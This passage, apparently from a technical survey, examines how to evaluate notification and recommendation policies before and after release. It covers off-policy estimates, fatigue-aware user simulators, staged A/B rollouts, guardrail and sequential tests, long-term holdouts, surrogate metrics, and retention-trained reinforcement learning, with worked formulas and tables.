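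With only five versions, that correlation is very uncertain. In a later live test, a one-day reward would again have favoured versions that were middling or poor after 25 days, though the differences between versions were small. Lee and colleagues don't test a policy that decides whether to send. The risk is probably greater for such a policy, because sending more usually raises same-day activity.

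Several other recent methods address gaps in the log. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) handles rewards that are missing from some records. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) handles behaviour that changes after the log ends. *CASP* (2026) chooses among policies partly by how well the log covers each one. All three problems occur with notifications, where people often react weeks later and a policy may still be running months after it was trained.

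### Simulated users

A simulator can show what happens after a long series of choices that does not appear in the log. LinkedIn's simulator models the notification queue described earlier in four-hour steps. New notifications arrive at random, more often at busy times. The chance of a visit depends on how active the user is and on the badge count, which resets to zero after each visit. Some notifications reach the user from outside the queue.

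LinkedIn's simulated users never get tired of notifications or turn them off. This was acceptable because Yuan and colleagues used the simulator only to compare methods and trained the live policy entirely on real data. The same omission would be a serious flaw in a simulator used to approve policies. If a higher badge count makes visits more likely and nothing makes them less likely, extra messages can never reduce visits, so the policy that sends the most will tend to score best.

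General toolkits such as Google's RecSim let researchers give simulated users hidden interests and satisfaction that change with what they are shown. A similar tool can include fatigue. Karine and Marlin (2024), in *StepCountJITAI*, simulate an app that sends messages encouraging people to walk more. Each user has a habituation level h between 0 and 1, and a message has only 1 − h of its full effect. By default, each message raises h by 0.05, and each check without a message lowers it by 10%:

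$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; h_t + 0.05) & \text{if the app sends} \\ 0.9\,h_t & \text{if it waits} \end{cases}$$

The table shows the long-run effect of four regular schedules under these settings, without random variation. All figures are percentages of the full effect of one message.

| Schedule | Each message | Average per check | Average per check without habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
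| Every check | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Every second check | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Every third check | 74% | 25% | 33% |
| Every fourth check | 82% | 20% | 25% |

Sending at every check is the best schedule if users don't habituate, but the worst if they do, because they stop responding altogether after 20 messages. The simulator's result therefore depends on two numbers, 0.05 and 10%, that describe imaginary users of an exercise app, and a company would have to estimate these numbers for its own users.

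Karine and Marlin's simulated users can also give up on the app. The risk of this rises by 0.4 after a message that doesn't suit the user's situation, and falls by 10% after one that does or that is generic. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023) describes the original version, in which the user leaves for good when the risk reaches 1, so three unsuitable messages in a row are enough. Until then, the risk doesn't affect the reward, so a policy has to take later rewards into account to avoid losing the user.

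But sending nothing leaves the risk unchanged, and generic messages lower it. In this simulator, nobody leaves because of volume alone, and a policy could learn to send generic messages to reduce the risk. Adding fatigue to a simulator doesn't make it safe for approving policies unless the fatigue has the same causes as in real users.

Some newer simulators use language models to play the users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes some in which satisfaction and fatigue affect whether the user continues. These simulated users may still be too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people playing the same roles. The simulated users were too cooperative and didn't show realistic frustration, which made the systems being tested look more successful than they were. The paper also cites a project in which researchers told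 a simulated shopper to quit if it got too annoyed, but its behaviour still wasn't realistic. Both tests involved conversations, and nobody has shown that language models are better at imitating someone who gradually stops looking at a phone.

*UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, tests whether a simulator predicts a real person's next action from a recorded state. It separately tests whether the simulator behaves realistically when it runs freely to the end of a session. The second test matters more for notifications because small errors in modelling fatigue build up over weeks. *UserArena* also compares simulated and real behaviour within groups of users, such as very active ones.

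A simulator can reproduce the average behaviour in ordinary logs and still wrongly predict how people will respond to a change in notification volume. Pinterest's experiment with randomly assigned weekly maximums would be a better test. A trustworthy simulator should reproduce how many people unsubscribed at each maximum, including the highest.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Logs contain very little evidence about heavy sending. If the old policy would normally wait at all six checks in a day, 10% exploration produces six messages on only one such day in 64 million. Any estimate of how a new policy that sends all six would perform is therefore an extrapolation from days with one or two messages. Randomising the volume for a whole week, as Pinterest did, produces much better evidence, but some people have to receive the extra messages.

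The log also can't show harm that happens after it ends. LinkedIn's logs cover one week, so they can't show that someone stopped looking at notifications in the third week, however many users they include. Engineers can instead use a short-term sign of later harm, such as a fall in a person's open rate, but they need earlier experiments to show that it predicts the harm. Users who left before logging began are also missing, so the estimates describe the people who tolerated the old policy.

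The risk that a message leads someone to disable notifications is hard to estimate even when disablements appear in the log. In a million decisions where the old policy usually waits, exploration produces about 50,000 sends. If each send carries a 0.01% risk, about five people will disable notifications, and five cases are consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.023%. For the invented user with 100 future opens to lose, a message with a 2% chance of an open was worth sending only if the risk was below 0.02%. The range includes that threshold, so the log can't show whether the message was worth sending. Even with no disablements in 50,000 sends, the risk could be as high as 0.006%.

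Accuracy in predicting past actions can also be mistaken for value. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, found 24 papers that tested learned recommenders on logs, and 22 of them scored the recommender on whether it predicted the next item a user interacted with. They object that this method rewards policies for resembling the old one, ignores how recommendations change later behaviour, and can hide large overestimates of the value of actions missing from the data. For example, if the old policy chose randomly between two actions 10% of the time and otherwise took its usual action, a policy that always took the usual action would score 95%. A better policy would have to choose differently in some cases, so it would score lower.

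Ocejo and colleagues' main offline result for LinkedIn's Decision Transformer is also an accuracy score, the 96.7% mentioned earlier. With a check every four hours, the remaining 3.3% is about 1.4 decisions per person per week. If these were all extra messages sent to the same 5% of users, each of those users would get about 28 more a week. The accuracy score alone couldn't have ruled this out, though nothing suggests that LinkedIn's policy did it, and volume fell in the live test.

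Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, explain that predicting what someone will do next is different from predicting whether a recommendation will get them to do it. In their simulations, logs of recommendations and responses were a better guide to live performance than next-item prediction. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) recommends estimating the live measure directly from logged recommendations.

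Accurate value predictions can mislead in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues at Douyin found that their model's predicted values were between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual returns at every hour of the day. But the policy decides whether to send by comparing the value of sending with the value of waiting. If sending is worth 0.50 and waiting 0.51, overestimating only the value of sending by 5% would make the policy send when it should wait.

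Finally, the estimate used to test a policy may contain the same errors as the one used to train it. Deffayet and colleagues point out that if engineers train a policy to maximise a weighted estimate and then evaluate it with the same weights, it will look optimal whatever its true performance. Using different data and a different estimator for the evaluation reduces this problem, though it may not remove it.

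### A checklist before release

For Lee and colleagues, a good offline result justifies a live test but doesn't prove a gain. The checklist below has the same purpose. A company can use it to reject a bad policy early, and has to choose the exact limits before seeing the results.

| Check | What to do | Hold the policy back if |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Confirm that it has random decisions, their probabilities and unsent messages | The average weight is far from 1, which suggests that the probabilities are wrong |
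| Fixed limits | Replay past candidates through the caps, minimum gaps and quiet hours | A message breaks a limit |
| Reward | Compare the short-term reward with later outcomes in past experiments | Changes that raised the reward made later outcomes worse |
| Value | Use at least two estimators on users whose data played no part in training | They disagree about whether the new policy is better |
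| Evidence | Calculate the effective sample size | A few dozen people decide the result |
| Harm | Estimate disablements and unfollows per user, with intervals | The upper end of an interval is more than the company will accept |
| Volume | Estimate how many people would get each number of messages a day | More people would receive volumes that are rare in the log |
| Most-messaged users | Repeat the value and harm estimates for the top 5% and top 1% | Harm rises in either group, or there is too little data to tell |
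| Simulation | Run the policy with no fatigue, moderate fatigue and strong fatigue | It does better than the old policy only when there is no fatigue |

An average can hide harm to the users who would get the most messages under the new policy, who may not be the ones who get the most now. Engineers can't identify these users just by running the policy on each logged moment. If the new policy sends an extra message in the morning, the logged count at noon doesn't include it, so the policy may send a message at noon that it would have withheld with the correct count. The replay has to update the message count, the badge and the time since the last message after every changed decision, and use a model to predict visits.

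Zhang and colleagues reported Douyin's daily pushes in bands from none to more than 30, which is a useful format for the results. An app that sends less would need lower bands. The top band will usually have the least evidence. If only 17 people in a million match the new policy for a whole week, the top 1% of people will probably include none of them, and engineers will have to rely on one-step or state-marginalised estimates. If those are also too uncertain, the company can lower the cap to a volume that the log covers well and rerun the checks.

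## Testing a policy on real users

If a policy does well in offline estimates, the company can test it on real users with an A/B test, which randomly gives some people the new policy and others the old one. The company starts with a small group and widens the test if nothing goes wrong. A fault that sends someone 50 messages shows up within hours, but fatigue can take months to appear, so a policy can pass the early stages and still do harm. The company therefore leaves some people on the old policy for months after the release.

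### The first users

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a schedule for releasing new features at Uber. In its example, a feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and everyone on the fifth. Until the last day, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. Equal groups matter when a company combines results from several days. Suppose 1% of people have the new policy on Friday and 50% on Saturday, while everyone else has the old one. If people visit more on Saturdays, the new policy will look better just because most of its data comes from Saturday.

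LinkedIn releases a change to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, according to *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021). The steps below 50% limit the damage from a bad change. LinkedIn measures the effect at 50%, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. Engineers can fix small problems along the way, but the final version must run at 50% for at least one stage.

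The first stages are too small to detect fatigue. Suppose an app has 10 million users, and 1% of them disable notifications each month. In a first-day group of 100,000, about 33 people would disable them even without the new policy, and the company could reliably detect only a rise of about 70% or more. On the first day, it can check whether the policy sends roughly the expected volume, obeys the caps and doesn't crash the app.

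The company also has to decide whom to count. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that short tests can include too many very active people and miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. Their paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A notification test should assign people to groups before the app sends anything and keep counting all of them, including those who later disable notifications. If analysts compare only the people who received a message, the groups are no longer alike, because the two policies chose different recipients.

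### Rules fixed in advance

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change. Spotify's rule uses four kinds of measure, shown here with examples for a notification policy.

| Kind of measure | Requirement | Notification example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | It improves | Days of activity per user |
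| Guardrail | It doesn't worsen by more than a fixed margin | Disablements per user, with a margin of 2% |
| Deterioration | It shows no significant worsening | App crashes, as well as both measures above |
| Quality | It confirms that the experiment ran properly | The groups are the planned sizes |

Each guardrail has to pass a *non-inferiority test*, which requires evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin. If every guardrail must pass, the company doesn't need a stricter significance level for each one, because a harmful policy would have to pass all of them. But a harmless policy can fail any of them by chance. If each of ten guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless policy, and the results are independent, all ten will pass only about 11% of the time. For all ten to pass 80% of the time, each needs a 98% chance of passing, which requires a little over twice as many users.

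Engineers who look at the results every day also need a suitable test. If a policy has no effect and they repeat an ordinary 5% test ten times as the data builds up, they will get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Uber's engineers used a sequential test, which stays valid however often they look. Its interval for the difference between the groups is

$$\hat\delta \pm \sqrt{\frac{V(V+\tau)}{\tau}\left(2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{V+\tau}{V}\right)}$$

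where δ̂ is the measured difference, V is its variance, α is the accepted rate of false alarms, and engineers choose τ to suit the size of effect they expect. If τ is ten times V and α is 5%, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test. Engineers can use this test to stop early for harm. They shouldn't stop a notification test early for success, because the extra visits from sending more come first.

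Companies differ in how strictly they apply guardrails. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that judge live tests of recommender systems, uses them mainly to flag risks for people to review. A change with a large benefit can go ahead even if a guardrail metric gets moderately worse. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends treating guardrails as hard limits. Hard limits suit disablement better, because an early comparison of benefit and harm will favour the policy that sends more.

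### Why disablement is hard to test

A common formula gives the number of users needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here p is the normal rate and δ is the change to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2(1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. Suppose 1% of users disable notifications each month, and the company wants to detect a relative rise of 2%, from 1% to 1.02%. Then δ is 0.0002 and

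$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.0002^2} \approx 4 \text{ million}$$

The test needs about 8 million users in total. The rise still matters, because in an app with 10 million users it means 2,000 more people disabling notifications every month.

The table gives the number of users per group for other changes and test lengths, with the same monthly rate.

| Relative rise to detect | One week | One month | Six months |
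|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 million | 4 million | 640,000 |
| 5% | 2.7 million | 630,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 680,000 | 160,000 | 26,000 |
| 20% | 170,000 | 40,000 | 6,400 |

Longer tests need fewer people because a larger share of them will have disabled notifications by the end. A company that can't wait six months has to accept a wider margin or rely on an earlier sign of harm, such as falling open rates.

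### When a result is not significant

A test that is too small will usually find no significant rise in people switching notifications off, even if there is one. In the live test of Kuaishou's timing system, *TIM* reports a 1% higher click rate and 0.1% more daily users than with notifications spread evenly over the day. The share of people switching notifications off rose by 0.448%, with a p-value of 0.47, and the engineers called this neutral. If they used an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.8% to a rise of about 1.7%, so a 2% rise is unlikely but a 1% rise is still plausible. That may be good enough, but only if Kuaishou would accept a 1% rise.

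Many companies consider a change harmless if the interval includes zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, object that this rule is easiest to pass with a small, noisy test. They propose calculating the expected harm instead. For a measure where a rise is bad, such as disablement, it is

$$H = s\,\phi(m/s) + m\,\Phi(m/s)$$

where m is the estimated rise, s is its standard error, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. H equals the chance that the change is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. For TIM, m is 0.448% and s is about 0.62%. Without prior knowledge about the likely effect, that gives roughly a 76% chance that disablement rose, by 0.7% on average if it did, so the expected harm is about 0.5%.

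Under this rule, noise counts against the policy. If two tests both estimate no change, with standard errors of 1% and 5%, both would pass the usual rule, but the expected harm is 0.4% in the first and 2% in the second.

Alcain and colleagues set a limit of 1% for blocking a change and 0.3% for sending it to people for review. They chose the 1% limit to fit a committee's 17 past decisions, and it reproduced all of them. When they predicted each decision from the others, they got one of the three rejections wrong. The limits apply to a different measure, so a company would have to choose its own for disablement.

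A company can also leave the question of user harm open by reporting only benefits. *HGenPush* (2026), which describes a newer Kuaishou system, lists daily users, click rate and time in the app as its core measures.

### Keeping a group on the old policy

A *holdout* is a group of users who still don't have a change, or a series of changes, after everyone else gets it. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* describes how most product teams on Facebook's main app hold back 1% to 5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect of everything they released in that time, and then start again with a new group. According to Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, holdouts at Spotify have revealed changes that did well in individual tests but had a negative combined effect over several months.

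Notifications could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose five teams each test one extra message a day, and each finds a small rise in visits. If all five teams then release their messages, people get five extra messages a day, a volume that no team tested.

A small holdout can detect only fairly large differences in disablement. If the app with 10 million users holds back 1% of them, it can reliably detect a difference of about 9% after one month and 4% after six. The holdout also costs money, because engineers have to keep the old policy running and retrain its models. Without retraining, part of the difference will come from the old models being out of date.

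### Facebook's year-long test

Few companies test any change for a year. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. At one platform, a new framework meant to discourage stopping tests too early raised the average test length from 8.21 to 9.91 days, according to *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025).

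For more than a year, Facebook tested a filter that sent one group of people only the notifications it classified as relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that these people spent less time in the app at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. Smashing Magazine's *Design Guidelines For Better Notifications UX* (2025) adds that the lower volume improved user satisfaction.

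The result is direct evidence that a short test can favour the wrong notification policy. But Sigerson and colleagues report only the direction of the changes. They don't say how large the changes were, how much they cut volume, how many users were in the test or how many turned notifications off. Without these figures, another company can't tell how long to run its own test or how large an early loss to accept. The filter also changed the number of notifications and their average relevance together, so the test supports removing less relevant notifications but is little evidence for removing relevant ones.

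Other changes in quality have taken months or years to show their full effect. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the holdout group's level after three months. Facebook switched off several quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a group of users. Those users' activity was higher by most measures after a month, but lower after two years.

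### Separating lasting change from first reactions

A long test of a policy that sends fewer notifications measures two effects at once. The app loses some visits every day because people have fewer notifications to open, but people may gradually pay more attention to the ones they still get.

Google had the same difficulty with *ad blindness*, in which people learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it practically impossible to separate this learning from the immediate effect of a change by statistical modelling, because the immediate effect shifted with the season and with other updates. They solved the problem by adding a *post-period*, in which two groups that have seen different ads for several months both see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced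 earlier.

A notification test could do the same by returning both groups to the old policy after three months. Suppose people who had been on the quieter policy then open 5.5% of their messages, while the others open 5%. The quieter policy has made people a tenth more likely to open a message, however much it reduced visits while it was running.

The drawback is that the answer comes only at the end. Google therefore added another group, drawn afresh each day, who saw the new ads for that day only and the usual ads otherwise. Comparing this group with people who had seen the new ads for months showed how much those people had learned so far.

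Notifications complicate both methods because many policies consider recent messages, so they would treat people with different histories differently even on the same day. Engineers can avoid this by applying one simple fixed rule to everyone during the comparison. They should also include people who have disabled notifications and record their opens as zero, because losing those people is part of the lasting change.

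In ten of Google's tests, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. If h is the time it takes for half of the change to occur, the share that has occurred after t days is

$$1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

Participants in the industry workshop estimated that changes to content ranking on social media take about a month to reach half of their long-term effect on daily users. If notification changes took as long, a one-week test would show 15% of the eventual effect, a two-week test 28%, Twitter's 33-day test 53%, and a three-month test 88%.

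Google used its long-term studies to justify cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Companies can't run every test for a year, so they often use early behaviour to predict later outcomes. One method is a *surrogate index*. A company might train a model on past users that takes their behaviour in the first two weeks and predicts their activity after 90 days. It then applies the model to both groups in a new two-week test and compares the predictions.

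*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that the method needs two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that once the company knows someone's early behaviour, knowing which policy they had wouldn't improve the prediction. If T is the policy, S is early behaviour, X is the user's earlier characteristics and Y is the long-term outcome, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T, S, X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$$

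The other assumption, comparability, is that early behaviour and later outcomes have the same relationship in the new test as in the training data.

Sending more notifications can violate both. Suppose that in past data, people who opened five messages in two weeks visited on 30 of the next 90 days, while those who opened ten visited on 40. A new policy sends twice as many messages, and people who used to open five now open ten. The model predicts ten more days of visits for each of them. But the people who opened ten in the past were probably keener to begin with, and the extra messages may have tired those who now open ten because of the policy.

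A workshop participant gave a similar example, in which activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past tests. A team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it has no reason to expect the same people to be more active on day 60. Participants generally agreed that a model learned from one kind of experiment works poorly on another, and that even a model learned from notification tests can go out of date.

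Predictions often work well elsewhere. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a Netflix study of 1,098 test arms from 200 experiments, in which predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches based on the predictions would have been wrong by the 63-day standard. Overall agreement can be higher because it includes changes that clearly aren't worth launching, which are easy to predict correctly. Workshop participants also found it hard to improve on using the early value of the measure they cared about, such as daily users in the first week. In Facebook's notification test, first-week daily users would have suggested the wrong direction of effect if they changed in the same way as time spent.

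Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested the method on public data from an experiment with 64,000 customers of a retailer. The predicted effect was off by 24.9%, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for broken assumptions raised a warning in 11% of the trials. In simulations, Chen found a range of violations of these assumptions that were large enough to make the intervals unreliable but too small to detect in most datasets. Larger samples made smaller violations detectable, but they also narrowed the intervals, so even smaller violations became harmful.

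Chen recommends a method that corrects the predictions with real outcomes. People usually join a test over several weeks, so the company knows the long-term outcome for the earliest ones before the rest. The estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{early}} + \lambda\,(\hat f_{\text{all}} - \hat f_{\text{early}})$$

where τ̂ with the label "early" is the measured effect among the first people to join, the two f̂ terms are the predicted effects for everyone and for those first people, and λ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 more visits a week for everyone and 0.4 for the first people, whose actual gain was 0.1. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.2 visits, instead of 0.5.

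This works only if the people who joined early resemble those who joined later, and enough of them have experienced the outcome. In a sample of 30,000 people where purchases were rare, Chen's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85.0% of the time. Users rarely disable notifications either, so a company may still have too few cases.

### Does restraint pay for itself?

Facebook's notification test and Google's cut in ads support the view that a company that sends fewer notifications or shows fewer ads will eventually recover what it loses at first. But growth teams can cite lasting gains from sending more. First Round Review's *The Tenets of A/B Testing from Duolingo's Master Growth Hacker* quotes Gina Gotthilf, Duolingo's vice president of growth, as saying that a red dot on the app's icon raised daily users by 6%, and an improved version by a further 1.6%.

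Pinterest tested badges for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the early gain was nearly three times the lasting one. In a post quoted in *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024), a Japanese developer's note recommending badges, a former Pinterest engineer says that some people who would otherwise have rarely or never visited became casual or core users.

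| Change | Users | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Facebook users | More than a year | Time spent fell, then rose above the control group's |
| Instagram chose digest recipients by uplift | People eligible for daily story digests | Not given | Substantially lower volume, with no decline in engagement |
| Google cut mobile search ads by half | People searching on phones | Two years of gradual cuts | Good for users and the business, without figures |
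| Pinterest added badges | Pinterest app users | More than a year | Daily users up 7%, later 2.5% |
| Duolingo added a red dot | Duolingo app users | Not given | Daily users up 6%, then a further 1.6% |
| Twitter sent every selected message | Twitter users with notifications on | 33 days | Daily users up by 0.41% to 0.50% |

These results are compatible. A badge makes no sound and stays on the app icon, so it probably annoys people less than a push alert. Badges can also help people who rarely visit, while Facebook's filter removed the least relevant messages from people who were already getting others. Neither test shows what would happen if Pinterest added push alerts or if Facebook removed badges.

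Google's result may not carry over to every kind of unrequested message either. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook has a long-term holdout group that mostly sees no ads, to measure the combined effect of its experiments. Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) studied 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. The estimates were precise enough to suggest that people dislike the ads only slightly, or that the ads have offsetting benefits.

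Some people also say they want notifications. The Engaging News Project reports that, in the news experiment described earlier, 37% of people aged 50 or over who had been assigned alerts from CNN or BuzzFeed said they were very likely to keep them, compared with 27% of those aged 30 to 49 and 17% of those aged 18 to 29. These figures show what people intended after about two weeks, not what they did later.

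Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign after a typical test. Microsoft's researchers reported finding no experiment with significant results in opposite directions. But companies usually end very good and very bad tests early, so the long tests that remain are not typical. The participants also listed changes to content quality as an exception, and Facebook's filter was such a change.

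The dispute depends mainly on how much attention people regain, and how quickly. Suppose removing weak messages reduces visits by 0.3% immediately, while renewed attention eventually increases them by b, with half of that gain in the first month. The table shows the net change in visits for two values of b.

| Eventual gain from attention | After 14 days | After 33 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
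| 0.5% | −0.16% | −0.03% | +0.20% |
| 0.2% | −0.24% | −0.19% | −0.10% |

The quieter policy breaks even after about 40 days in the first case and never in the second. A two-week test would show a loss in both, so a company has to test for longer or use a post-period to tell which case applies. If the quieter policy reduces visits in the long run, the company can't justify it by engagement but can still choose it for the users' sake.

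### After release

A policy's behaviour can change after release even if nobody edits it. O'Brien and colleagues noted that different ranking models can give the same tweet different scores, which would make any cut-off based on those scores unreliable. Each day, Twitter used the previous 24 hours of data to refit the curve that converts scores into predicted open rates. If people now open only 4% of notifications with a score of 0.05, the policy treats that score as a 4% chance of an open.

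When the cut-off is based on the chance of an open, this correction makes the policy send fewer messages as people lose interest. Instagram's digest system, which sends a fixed share of the highest-ranked digests, would keep its volume steady even if all of them became less useful, so steady volume isn't enough to show that such a policy still works. The company can check by continuing to drop a small random share of messages and measuring the uplift from the rest.

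Sigerson and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns from new data keeps changing even without active development, so the live test covers only its first version. Engineers can put each new version through the offline checks and give it to 1% of users before it replaces the previous one. They also need to compare each version with the holdout, because small changes add up. If each weekly version sends 1% more than the last, no single week will look alarming, but volume will be about 68% higher after a year.

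*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends tracking retention at seven and 30 days, along with signs of fatigue. A company can combine these measures with faster ones to decide when to roll back to the old policy. It should set the exact limits for a rollback before release.

| Trigger | Compare with | Typical delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets more messages than the cap allows | The cap | Minutes | Stop sending and roll back |
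| Total volume leaves the expected range | The live test | Hours | Roll back automatically |
| More people get the highest daily volumes | The live test | A day | Stop retraining and investigate |
| Predicted and actual open rates move apart | The previous week | Days | Refit the predictions, and roll back if the gap remains |
| Disablements per user cross the sequential limit | The holdout | Weeks | Roll back, then investigate |
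| Activity or retention falls below the holdout's | The holdout | Months | Review the reward and the policy |

A rollback doesn't bring back people who have already disabled notifications. In the app with 10 million users, a fault that doubled the monthly rate would lead about 3,300 more people to disable them each day. If the company waited ten days to be certain, that would add up to 33,000 people, whereas a false alarm would only put users back on the old policy for a few days. For large, sudden changes, the company should therefore roll back first and investigate later.

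The holdout makes a rollback easier because the old policy is still running and its models are up to date. After the rollback, everyone is on the same policy again, as in Google's post-period. If the people who had the new policy still open fewer messages than the holdout, or fewer of them can be reached, the difference measures the lasting damage.

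## When long-term engagement is the wrong goal

Training a policy on long-term engagement can reduce over-sending whose harm short tests miss. In the earlier break-even example, the policy held a message back only when opens months away counted toward its reward. But a longer horizon can also make a policy send more, because the policy is then rewarded for any habit its messages create.

### Turning inactive users into regular ones

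In *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), Facebook's engineers argue for reinforcement learning using the example of an inactive user with little interest in recommendations. A system that judges each day separately would never rate a message to this person as worth sending. Liu and colleagues argue that enough recommendations, sent in several waves, could turn the person into a regular user, so a system that plans ahead would do better in the long run.

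In an invented example, each message to an inactive user immediately adds 0.02 visits but carries a penalty of 0.05 visits. Ten messages therefore lose 0.3 visits, but they also have a 5% chance of creating a habit of 0.3 extra visits a day. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the habit is worth 3 visits and a 5% chance of it is worth 0.15, which is less than the 0.3 lost, so the policy waits. With a factor of 0.99, the habit is worth 30 visits and a 5% chance of it is worth 1.5, so the policy sends all ten. The risk that the user will disable notifications has little effect on this choice, because someone who rarely visits has few visits to lose.

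Facebook's actual policy chose how many promotional notifications of one type to schedule for each user on a given day, from six options. Its reward was

$$R(s, f) = m(s) - \epsilon f$$

where m combines two daily metrics that Liu and colleagues don't name, f is the number of messages and ε is the penalty for each. The penalty represents computing resources, not harm to the user. The engineers used Q-learning to estimate the value Q of each option from data on 0.5% of users.

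In early tests, total volume drifted by 10% to 20% as behaviour changed from day to day. The engineers therefore added an adjustable number between 0 and 1, the Effective Factor (EF), and chose the smallest number of messages that satisfied

$$Q(s,f) \ge Q_{\min} + EF\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

Suppose one message is worth 10, two are worth 11.5 and three are worth 12. The user gets three messages with EF at 1 and two with EF at 0.75. An automatic controller lowered EF whenever total volume exceeded the product team's target.

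The engineers tested the system on five types of notification, with about 50 million users for each, against hand-written rules.

| Notification type | Messages | Daily metrics | Metrics per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +6.6% | +12% |
| 2 | −7.6% | +11.7% | +19% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +17.2% | +16% |
| 4 | −5% | Neutral | +5% |
| 5 | +6.3% | +12.3% | +6% |

When the engineers left out the penalty for each message, the improvement in metrics per message fell, and they stopped the test early. The policy still needed the penalty even though it planned ahead. But its planning horizon was short. The engineers tried discount factors from 0.25 to 0.9, and even at 0.9 a visit 30 days away counts for only about 4% as much as one today.

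For one type of message, Liu and colleagues break the results down by activity. Volume fell by 20.6% among very active users and by 10.8% among the least active, and both metrics rose in every group. The policy evidently didn't flood inactive people with these messages. However, the engineers grouped people by their activity during the test, so anyone who became a regular user because of the messages would have counted as active. The breakdown therefore can't show whether the policy created habits, and the paper doesn't report disablements.

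### Recommenders trained for retention

Some video feeds now train directly on how soon people come back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe such a policy at Kuaishou. Each time a user requests videos, the policy sets weights for eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. The policy's main goal is to minimise

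$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

where T is the time between the end of session i and the start of the next. Outside events and personal habits also affect that time, so the engineers divide it by a prediction of how long the user would take. They train separate policies for very active and less active people. Because returns can take hours or days, the policy also gets immediate rewards for watch time and interactions.

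Kuaishou compared the policy with a standard method of searching for good weights. The gains grew slowly for 80 days, then faster until about day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of them. By then, people opened the app 0.45% more often, daily users were up 0.2%, and next-day retention was up 0.053%.

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, but they don't report asking users whether they were satisfied. Their discount factor was 0.95 per session, so a return 20 sessions away counts about 36% as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 20 sessions is only four days. The policy can therefore learn to bring people back within days without learning whether they will be glad of it a year later.

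Newer systems reward different things. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes another Kuaishou system, which estimates the long-run value of a viewer's relationship with each creator. In a test on 20% of users, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *RecoMind* (2025) plans only within a session. In a test with 40 million users of a video streaming platform, it raised the number of watch events by 8.85% compared with a policy that looked one step ahead. *RecoMind* counts this as higher satisfaction, but people may also start more videos because they keep abandoning them.

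Pinterest uses a more deliberate signal, since saving a pin at least suggests that the person wants to find it again. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) models whether people will return to pins they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

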